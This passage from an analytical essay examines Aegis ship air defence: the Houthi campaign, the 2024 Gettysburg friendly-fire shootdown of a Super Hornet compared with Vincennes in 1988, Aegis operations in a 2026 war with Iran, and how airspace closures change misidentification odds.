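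The Houthi attacks therefore tested whether a ship could stay ready for months within range of the launchers, not whether Aegis could survive a saturation raid. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare, said crews had to "get it right every single time" (Vergun, 2024, *Admiral*). A crew that handles 99 per cent of engagements correctly has only a 60 per cent chance of getting through 51 without a mistake (0.99⁵¹), assuming one engagement does not affect the next.

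Reports of the warning time are vague. The Maritime Executive says that crews in the confined Red Sea had "seconds" to decide whether to fire at an anti-ship missile. The 600-knot sea-skimming missile in the earlier horizon example gave the crew about a minute and a half of warning, part of which they would need to launch an interceptor and for it to reach the missile. A drone flying at the same height but at 100 knots, an illustrative speed, would take almost ten minutes to arrive. A radar aircraft overhead could lengthen both warning times by detecting threats beyond the ship's horizon.

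The Navy has said little about how crews told these weapons from airliners. No Aegis ship is known to have fired at an airliner during the campaign. This is better evidence than the four quiet deployments of the 1980s because, according to Janes, 26 Navy ships had operated in the danger zone by January 2025. But even with no such mistake in 26 deployments, the risk could be as high as 11 per cent per ship, at the confidence level used earlier. Nobody has published how many airliners came within range.

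Crews did misidentify military aircraft. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship without Aegis fired missiles at an American MQ-9 drone and missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned. In December 2024 an Aegis cruiser mistakenly shot down a friendly aircraft.

### Gettysburg fires on the carrier's own jets

The cruiser Gettysburg was the air-defence commander for the group around the carrier Harry S. Truman. It rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December 2024, and three days later the group launched its first strike on Houthi targets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and that its crew took no part in planning the strike.

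The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors with concerns. That night the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones amid reports of more drones in the air, according to an official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

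As the jets returned to Truman, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers aboard Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still approaching the carrier, and the crew had tagged them as "unknown". The cruiser's helicopter was also landing, so the crew had to reduce SPY-1 radar coverage until shortly before the shots.

Gettysburg's crew then mistook the two jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC, early on 22 December local time, the ship fired an SM-2 at each. The first jet, a tanker, had just refuelled the second. Its crew watched the missile climb, assumed it was chasing a drone and ejected when it turned towards them. The second jet's crew switched on their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

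Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but according to Seck, the carrier group's battle watch captain did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

### What silence meant with faulty equipment

Three automatic aids should have marked the jets as friendly. The first was IFF, including Mode 5, the encrypted mode that replaced Mode IV. The second was a position message that aircraft send over Link 16, a military data link. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a personal essay on the case, explains that this message goes out without the pilot speaking. The third was a network that pools ships' radar data.

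Gettysburg's IFF display sometimes showed old replies, failed to show Mode 5 or did not match replies with the pooled tracks. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. TWZ reports that the operators on duty did not know IFF was failing.

Their not knowing about the faults may have mattered as much as the faults themselves. Suppose each of the three aids independently misses a friendly aircraft one time in ten. All three would miss it only once in 1,000 times, so a missile would be 1,000 times more likely than a friendly aircraft to go unmarked. With two aids out of service, it would be only ten times more likely, but a crew unaware of the faults could still judge an unmarked contact as if all three were working.

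If there are 20 friendly aircraft in the air for every missile, the chance that an unmarked contact is a missile is:

- with all three aids working, 1,000 / (1,000 + 20) ≈ 98 per cent
- with only one working, 10 / (10 + 20) ≈ 33 per cent

The screen would look the same in both cases, so an operator who thinks all the aids are working will be almost sure of a conclusion that is probably wrong. The numbers are illustrative, and real faults are unlikely to be independent, but investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

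A senior officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. American Homefront Project (2025) reports that Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, so the system's age is a poor explanation.

### Who should have stopped the shots

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. A strike group official told investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise at sea longer than two days.

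Investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that operators across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

A calculation based only on lives would have favoured firing. Each jet carried two people. If a missile hit on the carrier would kill 2,700, as in the earlier example, firing costs fewer lives on average once the chance of an attack exceeds 2 in 2,702, which is under 0.1 per cent. Even if a hit would kill only 37, as on Stark, the threshold is about 5 per cent. By that reasoning, a captain should fire at almost anything that might be a missile, including many of his own aircraft.

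Checking first might still have been the better choice. Truman's crew presumably expected both jets, since they were approaching to land, and a short exchange with the carrier might have identified them. The time Hodges had to check depended on the contacts' speed and distance, which neither TWZ nor Seck gives. The Navy removed much of the investigation before publishing it, so outsiders can do little to check the finding about time.

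Investigators also thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. That standard seems hard to meet, because the shots were only about a minute apart. The five minutes without a cease-fire order are harder to excuse, particularly with a third friendly aircraft already targeted. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility and wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the group.

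Hodges left the ship in January 2025. TWZ and Seck write that the Navy relieved him, but the Station HYPO essay says he left in a change of command, not a dismissal for cause. The Navy has not published any punishments.

### Gettysburg and Vincennes compared

The table sets both cases against the assumptions in the original design.

| Design assumption | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
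| Many attackers arrive together | False; one airliner, during a gun battle | Partly true; four weapons shot down that night |
| The attackers are fast missiles | False | True of some |
| Warning begins far out | False; first detection at 47 miles | Not published |
| A fast contact that gives no friendly reply is an enemy | False; an airliner cannot give a military reply | False; the equipment for showing friendly replies was faulty |
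| Fighters and radar aircraft support the ship | False in practice; none close enough to help | True, though the radar aircraft had a fault |
| Land is distant | False | False |
| Neutral traffic is sparse | False | Played no reported part |

Gettysburg's situation was much closer to the one Aegis was designed for. It was guarding a carrier against cruise missiles while the carrier's own fighters flew home, relying on encrypted replies to identify them as friendly. A crew can therefore misidentify an aircraft even without airliners nearby or a crowded coast.

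On both ships, the assumption that a contact without a friendly reply is an enemy proved wrong, but the two cases need different remedies. Software engineers can repair an IFF display, and pilots from the same carrier can train with the cruiser's crew. Neither measure would have protected Flight 655, which had no encrypted transponder and was not part of any military network.

Unlike the crew of Vincennes, Gettysburg's crew had faulty data, although investigators thought they still had enough information to avoid the mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that crew members relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Less and Carlson had also trusted Aegis in 1988, when the technology was right but the spoken reports were wrong.

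Calling the contact a missile also removed the safeguard of a radio warning, because a missile has no pilot to hear one. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the shots told investigators that there had been no warning, according to Business Insider. The crew of Vincennes believed that they were tracking a piloted aircraft and sent several warnings by radio. The pilots of Flight 655 never answered, but a Super Hornet crew on a Navy frequency very probably would have.

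### Aegis ships in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 brought Aegis ships back to the Strait of Hormuz. On 4 May the destroyers Truxtun and Mason entered the Gulf while Iran attacked with missiles, drones and small boats. The Maritime Executive (2026) reports that neither ship was hit and that American forces destroyed half a dozen boats. Three days later the two ships left the Gulf with a third destroyer, Rafael Peralta. CENTCOM (2026), the American command for the region, says its forces intercepted another mixed attack.

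A simultaneous attack by boats and from the air, in the same strait, is close to what Vincennes faced and to the trial that the Navy cancelled in 2015 and 2016. It is still hard to judge how well Aegis did, because other air defences helped the destroyers on 4 May and nobody has published how many weapons each ship stopped.

The destroyer Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a 12-month deployment, partly near the strait (Bahtic, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, 2026). In September Iran fired two ballistic missiles at a carrier and a destroyer, and CENTCOM said both ships evaded the attacks (Michigan Public, *U.S. and Iran trade attacks on ships as fighting flares up again*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards have claimed more success, including hits on two destroyers (Naval Today, *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US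 Navy destroyers*, 2026).

The mistaken shootdowns reported so far did not involve Aegis ships. CENTCOM blames Kuwaiti air defences for the loss of three F-15Es on the night of 1 March, American time (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Janes mentions an uncorroborated report that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three. On 4 December the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Abraham's *Iran war* (2026) counts at least four American fighters lost to friendly fire since the war began.

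### Closing the sky

On the first day of the war, eight states closed their airspace to all commercial traffic: Bahrain, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Kuwait, Qatar, Syria and the United Arab Emirates (ch-aviation, 2026). They did so to protect airliners from the war as a whole, not from Aegis in particular, but the closures also removed most of the neutral aircraft that Aegis crews might have mistaken for threats.

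How much closing the airspace to airliners helps depends on what else is flying. Suppose ten airliners and two attackers pass within a ship's range in an hour. Before any checks, the chance that a given contact is an attacker is 2 in 12, or 17 per cent. Without the airliners, it is 100 per cent. If 20 friendly military aircraft also pass within range, the chance is 2 in 32, or 6 per cent, with the airliners and 2 in 22, or 9 per cent, without them. Closing the airspace then makes little difference to the odds, because the crew still has to distinguish two attackers from 20 friendly aircraft.

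The Kuwaiti incident fits this. Kuwait had closed its airspace to airliners by then, and its forces still shot down three friendly jets.

Closing the airspace also increases the danger to any airliner still in the air. A ship's crew told that all civil traffic has stopped will be quicker to treat a late or lost flight as an attacker. Gettysburg's observers held a similar belief, that every friendly jet had landed. The risk is probably greatest in the first hours. Miller (2026), writing for an aviation jobs site, says more than 40 aircraft diverted in flight on the night the strikes began. An aircraft that leaves its planned route at short notice is harder to match to a timetable or flight plan.

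Airlines cancelled more than 3,400 flights at seven airports on 1 March alone, according to Fortune (2026). Assuming, for illustration, 150 passengers a flight, this affected about half a million people. Airlines from elsewhere could fly around the region, but the Gulf airlines had their hubs inside the closed airspace (AirlineRatings, *Middle East airspace closures ground major airlines and disrupt flights worldwide*, 2026). The three largest Gulf airlines normally carry about 90,000 connecting passengers a day, according to Travel Tomorrow (2026). TRT World reports that the restrictions also raised operating and insurance costs for airlines worldwide.

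Governments will accept an airspace closure in a major war, but they would have been unlikely to accept one for the whole of the tanker escorts of 1987 and 1988, when commerce continued around occasional skirmishes. A closure ordered when the shooting started on 3 July 1988 would have had to reach Bandar Abbas within four minutes to stop Flight 655 from taking off. Holding departures at that one airfield until the gun battle was over would have caused very little disruption, but someone would have had to tell the tower that a battle had begun under the air route.
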